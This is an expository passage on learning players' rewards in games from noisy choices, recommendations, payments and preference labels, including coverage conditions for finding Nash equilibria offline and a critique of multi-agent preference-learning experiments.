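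Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, use such ratios to describe every correlated equilibrium of a two-player coordination game with two actions each. They note that when one action dominates the other, meaning it is better whatever the other player does, the set of equilibria contains only one point. Defecting dominates in Ana and Ben's game, so they would both defect at equilibrium whether the two gains from defecting were 2 and 1 or 200 and 1.

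### Why noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones

If Ana always chooses the best action, an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. If she makes mistakes, and makes them less often when they lose her more reward, the observer can infer the size of each loss from how often she makes that mistake. The standard model of this, logit quantal response, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a player's own actions, so the log-odds of choosing one action over another are $b$ times the difference in expected reward.

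With $b = 1$, Ana defects 73% of the time if she knows that Ben will defect, and 88% of the time if she knows that he will cooperate. The log-odds are 1 and 2, which are her gains from defecting. A perfectly rational Ana would defect every time in both cases, so nobody could recover either gain from her choices.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general result. In a Stackelberg game, a leader announces a strategy, which may be randomised, and a follower responds to it. If the follower's choices have logit noise and the leader can see their exact probabilities, the leader can recover the follower's payoffs using only as many well-chosen strategies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. The payoffs are recovered up to a constant for each of the leader's actions, which is the added term $t_i$ in strategic equivalence.

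If the leader sees only individual choices, it needs more observations, and halving the error takes about four times as many. This still compares well with earlier methods for perfectly rational followers, whose worst-case number of observations grows exponentially with the size of the game. Wu and colleagues' experiments used synthetic games, so they don't show how well the method works on people.

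The method assumes that the leader knows $b$. Wu and colleagues cite experiments on human behaviour that put $b$ between 4 and 16, for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. That range alone makes the size of the rewards uncertain by a factor of four. The model must also correctly describe why players make mistakes. If Ana sometimes cooperates out of habit, a learner using the model would underestimate how much she gains from defecting.

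A moderate amount of noise works best for estimating rewards. Ana gains 2 by defecting when Ben cooperates. With $b = 1$, 1,000 of her choices give an estimate of this gain with a standard error of about 0.1. With $b = 0.1$, her choices are nearly random and the standard error rises to 0.64. With $b = 5$, she would cooperate only about once in 22,000 choices, so 1,000 choices would probably include no mistakes from which to estimate the gain.

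Noise also helps less if the observer can't vary what the other players do. Freihaut and Ramponi show that at a noisy equilibrium, a player's choices reveal its rewards only as an average over the others' actions. Suppose both players are noisy enough to cooperate 30% of the time, and an observer knows $b$. How often Ana defects reveals only her average gain from defecting, 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. A gain of 2.2 when Ben defects and a loss of 0.8 when he cooperates would give the same average. In that case Ana would want to cooperate whenever Ben did, and mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium.

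Freihaut and Ramponi use noise partly to obtain a unique equilibrium, so that the observer doesn't have to work out which one the players chose. Uniqueness requires enough noise. In a Stag Hunt that pays each player 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, players with $b = 5$ have one noisy equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which each hunts stag less than 1% of the time.

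They also show that rewards become identifiable, up to a constant, in a zero-sum game where each player's reward is the sum of a term for its own action and a term for its opponent's. But in a one-step game the opponent's term doesn't affect incentives, so each player's best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does, and little strategic interaction remains.

### Learning from recommendations

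An observer who can influence the players can learn more. Alanqary and colleagues study a moderator who doesn't know anyone's rewards and can only make recommendations, as a navigation app does for drivers. In each round, the moderator announces a probability distribution over joint actions, draws a joint action from it and privately tells each player their part. Each player can use the distribution and their own recommendation to work out what the others have probably been told. The moderator then sees what everyone does.

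If the moderator randomises its recommendations, each player faces a gamble whose odds the moderator controls. In the café game, suppose the moderator tells Ana to go to the second café. If she switches to the first, she gains 2 if the moderator has sent Ben there and loses 1 if it has sent him to the second. If Ben is $\tau$ times as likely to be at the second café as at the first, her expected gain is proportional to $2 - \tau$, so she has reason to switch when $\tau$ is below 2. The moderator can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. Starting from a range of 0 to 4, twelve halvings leave a range less than 0.001 wide. The threshold equals the ratio of Ana's possible gain to her possible loss.

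Alanqary and colleagues consider two models of how players respond to a recommended action. In the best-response model, each player chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In their quantal-response model, a player may choose any action at least as good as the recommended one, and larger improvements are more likely. This differs from the usual logit model, in which players sometimes choose actions worse than the recommended one. The moderator doesn't know how noisy the players are, so it records which actions they choose but not how often.

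With two actions, both models reveal the same threshold. They differ once a player has at least three. Suppose Ana can also wait in the square between the cafés, and consider two possible sets of payoffs for her:

| Ana's choice | Version A: Ben at first café, at second café | Version B: Ben at first café, at second café |
|---|---|---|
| First café | 4, 0 | 5, −3 |
| Square | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Second café | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

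In both versions, Ana's best choice is the second café if Ben's chance of going to the first is below 1/4, the square if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and the first café if it is above 3/4. But the versions aren't strategically equivalent, because she starts to prefer the first café to the second when Ben's chance of being there passes 1/2 in version A and 7/12 in version B. If she always made the best choice, no recommendation could reveal this difference, because the square is better than either café at both points. In the quantal-response model, the moderator could recommend the second café to her with Ben's chance of going to the first at 0.55. She would sometimes go to the first café instead in version A, but never in version B.

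Alanqary and colleagues prove that, in general, quantal-response feedback identifies the players' rewards up to strategic equivalence. The exceptions are coincidental special cases and games in which some action is never better than another. Best-response feedback leaves a larger set of possible rewards, which they describe geometrically. If each of a player's actions is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against each combination of the other players' actions, best responses determine the angles of the shape these points form but not the lengths of its sides.

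The extra ambiguity doesn't affect exact Nash or correlated equilibria, because they depend only on which actions are best against each belief about what the other players will do. It would matter if the game changed. For example, if the square closed, Ana would choose differently in the two versions whenever Ben's chance of going to the first café was between 1/2 and 7/12.

The theorem doesn't cover Ana and Ben's original game, because cooperating is always worse than defecting. Whatever distribution a moderator used, Ana would still have a reason to defect when told to cooperate. The moderator would learn that both her gains from defecting are positive, which is enough to find the equilibrium, but would not learn the ratio between them. The frequencies in Wu and colleagues' model would reveal that ratio, but this requires assuming a particular form of noise.

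The number of distributions that the moderator has to try is at most proportional to

$$n \, m \, M \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $m$ is the largest number of actions that any player has (in earlier sections it was the number of players), $M$ is the number of joint actions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the rewards. Because of the logarithm, each extra decimal place of precision adds about the same amount of work. The work grows much faster with $M$. For six players with five actions each, $nmM$ is 468,750.

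Each distribution also takes repeated trials, since a player may not choose a better action the first time one is available. Checking whether a player with $m_i$ actions would ever choose a particular one takes up to $m_i e^{bC} \ln(1/\delta)$ trials, where $C$ is the largest difference in reward between two of its actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. Players who strongly favour their best action take longer to reveal how the others compare. With three actions, $C = 5$ and a 1% chance of error, the bound is 14 trials at $b = 0$, about 2,050 at $b = 1$ and about 304,000 at $b = 2$.

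The moderator can give good recommendations without learning the rewards this precisely. Alanqary and colleagues' second algorithm keeps track of all the rewards that fit the players' past choices. It picks a central guess, computes a correlated equilibrium for it and recommends actions from that equilibrium. It continues if everyone complies, but a deviation rules out the guess and many others on the same side of it.

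The algorithm's regret is the total that players stood to gain by switching from the recommended actions to the ones they chose. Over $T$ rounds, it grows at most in proportion to $nM \log T$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles this bound, and the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. The bound holds for both models of behaviour, which is consistent with best responses being enough to find exact equilibria. But low regret only means that players have little reason to disobey, so the moderator would end up recommending mutual defection to Ana and Ben.

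These results assume that Ana evaluates her options as if Ben will do what the moderator told him. This is a strong assumption, because the moderator learns from recommendations that players have reason to disobey, and a sophisticated Ana would expect Ben to disobey some of his. Alanqary and colleagues prove theorems but don't test the method on people.

### Learning by paying the players

Payments remove more of the ambiguity. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an outside payer adds money to the players' rewards and watches how they respond. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues of earlier sections.) The players only have to be no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run each does about as well on average as it would have done with its best fixed action. They need not be at equilibrium, or even know their own rewards at first.

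Raising the payment for cooperating until Ana switches can fail to reveal her reward, because a learner's behaviour depends on its past. If Ana has already done better than any fixed action would have, she can ignore a new payment for many rounds and still count as a no-regret learner.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the payer adjust the payments every round, lowering the payment for the actions Ana is using and raising it for the others while keeping the total fixed. The average payments settle at levels that make all her actions worth the same to her. If Ben defects throughout, Ana gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the average payment for cooperating ends up 1 higher than for defecting. If Ben cooperates throughout, it ends up 2 higher. The payer keeps Ben's action fixed by signalling what he should do and paying him more to comply than he could gain by disobeying.

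The method recovers both of Ana's gains even though defecting dominates, without assuming any particular form of noise. It also fixes the scale, because the payer knows how much it pays. Only the added term $t_i$ remains unknown. Since that term doesn't change the size of any gain, the learned game has the same equilibria as the true one, both exact and approximate.

The drawback is slower learning. The number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by a power of $M$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method could reduce the error much faster, because the players' own learning has an error that shrinks slowly over time. The smallest sufficient total payment is also roughly proportional to the number of rounds needed.

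Once the payer knows the players' gains, it can calculate the payments needed to change their behaviour. To make mutual cooperation stable, it would have to pay Ana and Ben at least 2 each in every round in which it wanted them to cooperate. But the payments would be the same in the altered game, where mutual cooperation is the worst outcome for both players. In a one-step game, the payer cannot distinguish the two cases by observing how Ana and Ben respond to payments for their own actions. Either player could reveal which game they are playing by saying whether they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

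## What data does a Nash equilibrium require?

A fixed dataset records only some of the ways a game could go, so the learner has to evaluate many policies with little or no evidence. With a single agent, these gaps do no harm if the data cover the best policy well. In a game, data on the equilibrium alone are not enough, because whether a policy is an equilibrium depends on what each player would get by deviating from it.

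A single agent can protect itself by being pessimistic. For each policy $\pi$, the learner computes $\underline{V}^{\pi}$, the lowest value that the data leave plausible, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ for which this is highest. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*} - (\text{uncertainty about } \pi^*).$$

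The first inequality holds because a pessimistic value is a lower bound, and the second because the learner chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. If the data describe $\pi^*$ accurately, the chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as $\pi^*$. Policies that rarely appear in the data get low pessimistic values, so the learner avoids them without needing to learn their true values. According to Zhang and colleagues, two 2023 papers, by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, showed that this works for a single agent learning from preference data.

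This argument only needs lower bounds. To confirm an equilibrium, the learner also needs an upper bound on what each player could get by deviating, and plays in which nobody deviated don't provide one.

### Two games that fit the same data

Zhang and colleagues prove the point with two small zero-sum games. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants a high number in the table, while the column player chooses Left or Right and wants a low one.

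| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, Top gives the row player 0.5 more than Bottom whatever the column player does, and Left gives the column player 0.5 more than Right, so the equilibrium is Top-Left. In game 2, both preferences are reversed, so the equilibrium is Bottom-Right.

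Suppose the dataset contains only these two outcomes, in equal numbers. It then includes the equilibrium of whichever game is real. But both outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games, so under the Bradley–Terry model each label is equally likely to favor either outcome, and more labels wouldn't help identify the game. Observing the rewards directly wouldn't help either, because the games differ only in outcomes outside the dataset.

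The learner therefore has to give the same answer in both games. Let $p$ be the probability of Top in its answer and $q$ the probability of Left. The row player's expected reward is $0.5 + (p - q)/2$ in game 1 and $0.5 - (p - q)/2$ in game 2. In game 1, the row player could gain $(1-p)/2$ by always choosing Top, and the column player could gain $(1-q)/2$ by always choosing Left. In game 2, the possible gains are $p/2$ and $q/2$. The Nash gaps are

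$$\text{Gap}_1 = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \text{Gap}_2 = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

The gaps in the two games add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however many labels the learner has. Choosing Top-Left gives a gap of 0 in game 1 and 1 in game 2. If both players choose by tossing a coin, the gap is 0.5 in each game, and no answer has a smaller worst-case gap.

The data lack a comparison between Top-Left and Top-Right, which would distinguish the two games. These outcomes differ only in the column player's action. The row player's labels favour Top-Right with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.62$ in game 1 and 0.38 in game 2, and these probabilities are swapped for the column player. A majority vote among about 85 of the row player's labels on this pair would identify the game with a 1% chance of error.

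### Three kinds of coverage

To say how much data is enough, Zhang and colleagues assume a linear Markov game, in which the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are linear in the known features $\psi(s, \mathbf{a})$. They then summarise a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of paired plays in two kinds of matrix:

$$\Sigma^{r} = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau, \tau') \in \mathcal{D}} \big(\psi(\tau) - \psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau) - \psi(\tau')\big)^\top,$$

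$$\Sigma^{P}_h = \lambda I + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_h} x x^\top.$$

The first matrix describes the information in the data about rewards, where $\psi(\tau)$ again holds the features of the whole play, step by step. The second describes the information about transitions at step $h$, where $\mathcal{D}_h$ lists the feature vectors recorded at that step in both plays of every pair. The term $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant, keeps the matrices invertible.

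Rewards and transitions need separate matrices because the learner gets different evidence about each. It sees every transition directly, so each recorded step helps, regardless of the other play in the pair. It learns about rewards only from the difference between the two plays. If the plays are identical, the pair adds two observations to every transition matrix and nothing to the reward matrix. The data must therefore include both a record of a deviation and labels that compare it with the equilibrium, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

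For a feature vector $x$, the uncertainty under a matrix $\Sigma$ is $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$, which shrinks as the data contain more variation in the direction of $x$. If each combination of state and joint action has its own feature, $\lambda = 1$, and the dataset contains a combination 99 times at some step, the transition uncertainty there is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The uncertainty of a policy adds up both kinds over the plays that the policy would produce:

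$$U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big\|\bar\psi_h(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\big\|_{(\Sigma^{r})^{-1}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big\|\psi(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\big\|_{(\Sigma^{P}_h)^{-1}}\right],$$

where $\bar\psi_h$ is the feature vector of step $h$ padded with zeros to the length of a whole play. With $\pi^*$ now standing for a Nash equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of coverage. The last two columns count the outcomes that each requires in Ana and Ben's game, and in a one-step game with six players, five actions each and an equilibrium without randomisation.

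| Coverage | Quantity that must be small | Ana and Ben | Six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi^*)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i, \pi_i} U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ | 3 | 25 |
| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ | 4 | 15,625 |

For Ana and Ben, unilateral coverage requires data on mutual defection and on the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates. A dataset can therefore be good enough for finding the equilibrium without containing any data on mutual cooperation, which both players prefer to the equilibrium.

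Unilateral coverage can require a lot of data. If every player randomises over all its actions at the equilibrium, the data must cover every joint action. In a game with several steps, a deviation can also lead to states that the equilibrium never reaches, and the data must show what happens there when the other players keep to their equilibrium policies. Recordings of experts playing one another are unlikely to show this. Recordings of one weaker player among experts are more likely to, and Zhang and colleagues include such play in their experiments.

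The reward part of the measure is flawed because it counts uncertainty about a constant added to all of a player's returns, which comparisons can't reveal. If a one-step game's dataset repeatedly compares two outcomes, with $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty about each outcome's reward falls only to 0.71, while the uncertainty about their difference goes to zero. The Nash gap depends only on differences, so the learner can fix one recorded outcome's reward at zero and measure the others against it. This flaw doesn't affect the two-game argument, which only requires both games to produce the same data.

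### Minimising an upper bound on the Nash gap

Zhang and colleagues also prove that unilateral coverage is enough by giving an algorithm that succeeds with it. They adapted the algorithm from one Cui and Du designed for games with observed rewards.

It begins by fitting each player's reward weights $\hat\theta_i$ to that player's labels by maximum likelihood. Around the estimate it draws a confidence set, which contains the true weights with high probability:

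$$\Theta_i = \big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma^{r}} \le C_r\big\}.$$

The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. The optimistic reward for a state and joint action is the highest reward that any weights in the set give it, and the pessimistic reward is the lowest.

The algorithm then works backwards from the last step of the game to compute two values for each player and each candidate policy $\pi$. The pessimistic value $\underline{V}_i^{\pi}$ is what player $i$ gets from following $\pi$, using pessimistic rewards and subtracting a penalty where the transitions are uncertain. The optimistic value $\overline{V}_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}}$ is what player $i$ gets from its best response to the others, using optimistic rewards and adding a bonus where the transitions are uncertain. The algorithm returns the policy that minimises the summed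 difference:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[\overline{V}_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}} - \underline{V}_i^{\pi}\right].$$

Suppose the learner knows that Ana's and Ben's rewards lie between 0 and 10, and has enough data to know their exact rewards for every outcome except mutual cooperation, which nobody has played.

| Candidate policy | True Nash gap | Upper bound from the data |
|---|---|---|
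| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Only one defects | 1 | 6 |
| Both cooperate | 4 | 20 |

Mutual cooperation might be worth as little as 0 to Ana, and her best response to Ben's cooperation might be worth as much as 10, so she adds 10 to the bound. Ben adds 10 for the same reason. If only Ben defects, Ana could gain 1 by defecting too, which adds 1 to the bound. Ben gets 5, but as far as the learner knows, he could get 10 by cooperating, which adds another 5. Only mutual defection has a bound of zero, because the data cover it and both deviations from it.

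If a learner guessed the missing rewards and predicted 6 each for mutual cooperation, neither player would seem to gain by defecting for 5, and the learner might wrongly return mutual cooperation as an equilibrium. Whether unilateral coverage is enough therefore depends on the algorithm. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) studies games represented as trees of moves. Its algorithm learns a model of the game and computes an equilibrium from that model, and the paper proves that unilateral coverage is not enough for this algorithm.

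### Why unilateral coverage is enough

With high probability, the summed difference is at least as large as the true Nash gap for every policy, because it overestimates what each player could get by deviating and underestimates what the player gets now. The algorithm picks the policy with the smallest sum, so its sum is no larger than that of the equilibrium $\pi^*$. For the equilibrium, each player's term splits into three parts:

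$$\underbrace{\overline{V}_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}^*} - V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}^*}}_{\text{error about deviations}} + \underbrace{V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}^*} - V_i^{\pi^*}}_{=\,0} + \underbrace{V_i^{\pi^*} - \underline{V}_i^{\pi^*}}_{\text{error about the equilibrium}}.$$

The middle part is zero because nobody can gain by deviating from an equilibrium. Unilateral coverage keeps the other two small. Putting these steps together gives

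$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4m \max_{i, \pi_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*}\left[C_P \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\psi(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{(\Sigma^{P}_h)^{-1}} + C_r \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\bar\psi_h(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{(\Sigma^{r})^{-1}}\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues' theorem omits a factor of $m$, the number of players, which comes from summing over the players. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they set $C_P$ proportional to $dH$ and $C_r$ proportional to $\sqrt{dH}$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the dataset grows with the same mix of plays, and the learner has dealt with the unknown constant, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs.

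The stated size of $C_r$ looks too small for long games. The reward matrix gives every comparison the same weight, but a label carries little information when the answer is nearly certain. The information is proportional to $P(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the label favours the first play. This is 0.25 when the returns are equal, 0.0066 when they differ by 5, and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. A valid constant would have to grow steeply with the largest difference in return, and longer plays allow larger differences.

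The guarantee also depends on the linear model, whose features must be chosen correctly in advance. The final step searches over all joint policies, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Their experiments use a different algorithm, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Nika and colleagues extend the approach to corrupted labels. Later sections cover this extension and the difficulty of computing equilibria.

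The condition also refers to an equilibrium that nobody knows before solving the game, so whoever collects the data can't aim for unilateral coverage directly. Uniform coverage usually requires too much data. This matters less because the argument works for any equilibrium of the game, so the data only have to cover one of them and its deviations. The minimised sum also helps, because it is an upper bound on the Nash gap of the policy that the algorithm returns. If the model is right and the constants are valid, a small sum shows that the data were good enough. A large sum doesn't show whether the policy is bad or merely untested.

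### Is unilateral coverage necessary?

Zhang and colleagues describe unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient, but their formal counterexample only shows that single-policy coverage is insufficient. Many conditions lie between the two, such as covering the equilibrium and all deviations except one. To rule these out, they rely on an unproven claim that a Nash equilibrium is identifiable only if the data include all the neighbouring actions.

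The proof comes from *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), which studies observed rewards. Its example uses two games in which Top-Left is worth 0.25, Top-Right 0.5 and Bottom-Right 0.75. The data cover these three outcomes but not Bottom-Left, which is worth 0 in one game and 1 in the other. The equilibrium is Top-Left if Bottom-Left is worth 0 and Bottom-Right if it is worth 1. In both cases, Bottom-Left is the only deviation from the equilibrium missing from the data. For any policy, the Nash gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however much data the learner has.

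This result also holds for preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model can generate preference labels from rewards. An algorithm that could find the equilibrium from labels on these three outcomes could therefore also find it from the rewards, which Cui and Du show is impossible. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) credits the claim of necessity to Cui and Du.

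Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition guarantees success in every game, though particular games may need less coverage. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Zhang and colleagues assume, and both players favour Top-Left over Bottom-Right in 73% of a very large number of labels. The difference in reward is then 1 for each player, so Top-Left must give both players a reward of 1. No deviation could give either player a higher reward, so Top-Left is an equilibrium even if nobody has ever played Top-Right or Bottom-Left. Cui and Du also note that a different condition, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, might be enough.

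*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) shows how much weaker the requirement can be when the learner observes rewards. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who study preferences.) Its algorithm also minimises the difference between optimistic and pessimistic values, but it doesn't require linearity. The error depends on how well the data cover the deviation with the highest optimistic estimate, not on the worst-covered deviation. If the data cover the highest-estimated deviation badly, the bound can be stated in terms of a better-covered one, plus the difference between their optimistic estimates.

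In their example, each player has three actions and loses 0.25 by deviating from the equilibrium. The equilibrium outcome makes up a fraction $p_1$ of the data, and each of the four deviations makes up a much smaller fraction $p_2$. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires a number of samples proportional to $1/(p_2 \varepsilon^2)$. Their bound requires a number proportional to the larger of $1/p_2$ and $1/(p_1 \varepsilon^2)$. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound gives 20,000 samples and the unilateral coverage bound gives 10 million. The learner still has to see every deviation, but only often enough to know that it lowers the player's payoff, without measuring by how much.

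### Collecting comparisons during play

A learner that can ask for new comparisons doesn't need to know the equilibrium in advance. It can start with its best guess, ask each player to compare their strategy with the alternatives while the others' strategies stay fixed, and revise the guess if a player prefers an alternative. In a one-step game with six players and five actions each, checking one guess takes 24 different comparisons, each repeated to average out the noise. In Zhang and colleagues' two games, checking Top-Left would immediately produce the missing comparison.

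Krupa and Bemporad's method handles continuous decisions. In outline, each round computes an equilibrium of the game learned so far, with an extra term that pulls the players' decisions towards randomly chosen points. Each player then compares its decision in that solution with a slightly altered version of its estimated best response. The pull weakens over time, so the comparisons range widely at first and later concentrate on deviations near the estimated equilibrium. This gradually builds up something like unilateral coverage, but Barakat points out that the method has no guarantee of converging.

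Repeatedly revising a guess can produce a cycle that never reaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, some player has a reason to switch whenever a guess has no randomisation. Barakat's own method has each player compare two of its own actions once per round, and he proves that play converges to the set of Nash equilibria in ordinal potential games. In these games, a single function rises whenever a player switches to an action it prefers, so a series of improvements can't return to where it started. The comparison labels only have to be right more often than wrong, and they may be as noisy for large differences in reward as for small ones.

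Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before seeing its own part. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, but it can require more informative labels. Suppose the other players' behaviour makes action A better than action B by 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten and worse by 2 in the tenth. Action B is better on average, but a noiseless ranking in each round would favour A 90% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that when players rank actions by their current rewards, no algorithm can in general ensure that a player does about as well as its best fixed action.

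Positive results are possible when rewards change slowly enough over time, or when players rank all their actions by average reward so far and the rankings contain enough noise to reveal the size of the differences. If all players then use the proposed algorithms, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Barakat finds a similar limit for labels that reveal only which action is better. One can confirm a coarse correlated equilibrium from such labels only if it is made up entirely of Nash equilibria without randomisation.

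These three methods deal with one-step games, where a comparison involves single actions. *M3HF* (2025) collects human feedback while several agents train in a Markov game, but the feedback is free text, given at most five times, and each agent uses it to adjust its own reward function. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) deals with a single agent. It chooses batches of whole plays to compare according to how much the answers should reveal about the reward, and proves guarantees for the resulting policy. A version for general-sum games would have to choose pairs that reduce uncertainty about every player's deviations as well as about the policy.

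## What have the experiments shown?

Experiments on learning a separate reward function for each player have so far used simulated labels and tasks in which the trained players work as a team. They show that varied data often help the team score well. But they measure return rather than the Nash gap, so they don't show whether a learner can find an equilibrium between players whose interests conflict.

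### Four tasks and four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested their practical algorithm on four simulated tasks. In Spread, players try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two players must reach a target landmark that only the other knows at first, so they have to communicate. In Tag, three pursuers chase a faster prey. The fourth task is Overcooked, the cooking game.

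The researchers trained expert players with ordinary reinforcement learning and saved partly trained versions as weaker players. They then recorded play by experts only, by weaker players only, by players acting at random, and by one weaker player among experts, which approximates a unilateral deviation. Each dataset contained 38,400 plays, or 960 for Overcooked, and ten times as many labelled pairs. A program drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, using standardised returns multiplied by 5.

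The table gives the average return of the trained players. The mixtures are given as shares of expert play, play with one weaker player, play by weaker players only, and random play.

| Dataset | Mixture | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
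| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

The mixture of expert and other play in the data made almost no difference in Spread. In Reference, the players did badly only when the data was all expert play. In Tag, which requires precise movement, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

The effect was by far the largest in Overcooked, where replacing a quarter of the data with play by one weaker player among experts raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8. Results also varied less between runs as the data became more varied, with a reported spread of 55 for Mix-Expert, 27 for Mix-Unilateral and 3.5 for Diversified.

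Zhang and colleagues present this as support for unilateral coverage, but another explanation is possible. Play by one weaker player among experts is also play of intermediate quality, which Mix-Expert lacks. Comparing it with expert play could teach the reward model to tell good play from slightly worse play, whoever made the mistakes. Ruling this out would require a dataset with the same share of play by weaker players only in place of play by one weaker player among experts, and none of the four mixtures has this composition.

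Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two other learning algorithms. One of them, MABCQ, restricts players to actions that are likely in the data, and its Overcooked returns followed the same pattern (239.3, 215.0, 50.3 and 1.1). The other, MAIQL, reached only 16.6 with the Diversified data and zero with the rest. They conclude that all the tasks except Tag support their view across all the algorithms, but the Spread results don't really support it, because with both of these algorithms players did slightly worse on the Diversified data than on Mix-Expert, which contains no unilateral deviations.

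The experiments also included Spread with more players. With four players, the learned policies scored about −31 per player, while random play scored −50.8. With seven players, random play scored −23.6 and beat both learned policies, which scored −25.5 and −26.3.

### The penalty for rare actions

A learned reward function can be badly wrong about actions that the dataset rarely contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate the recorded players, and use it to estimate the probability $\pi_b(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$ that they would choose joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. The players then learn to maximise

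$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde r_i(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + \beta \log \pi_b(\mathbf{a}_h \mid s_h)\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is player $i$'s predicted reward after standardisation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action that the recorded players chose half the time costs 0.7, and one they chose 1% of the time costs 4.6. Zhang and colleagues cap the cost at 10 per step.

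The next table shows returns on the Diversified data for several values of $\beta$. The last column shows returns at the default $\beta$ (1 for Spread and Reference, 10 for Tag and Overcooked) without the smoothness penalty, which discourages jumps in predicted reward between steps.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | No smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.6 | −20.8 | −20.5 | −20.4 | −22.2 |
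| Reference | −19.7 | −18.9 | −18.3 | −18.5 | −21.9 |
| Tag | 4.1 | 11.0 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 149.5 | 238.9 | 240.0 | 240.0 |

The penalty for rare actions was essential in Tag and Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 10 and 100 and argue that the cap keeps the penalty from dominating the reward. However, the cap is 10, and a joint action receives the full penalty whenever its estimated probability is below 37% with $\beta = 10$, or below 90% with $\beta = 100$. The predicted rewards have a standard deviation of about 1 per player, so the penalty will often outweigh them.

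This makes it hard to tell how much the learned rewards contributed. One way to check would be to keep the penalty and replace the predicted rewards with zeros or random numbers. Imitation can't fully explain the results, because Pure-Expert gave the worst return in Overcooked even though expert play should be the best to imitate. But each dataset was used to train the reward model, the imitation model and the players, so varied data could have helped at any of these stages. Training players on each dataset with the true rewards would show how much of the benefit is unrelated to preferences.

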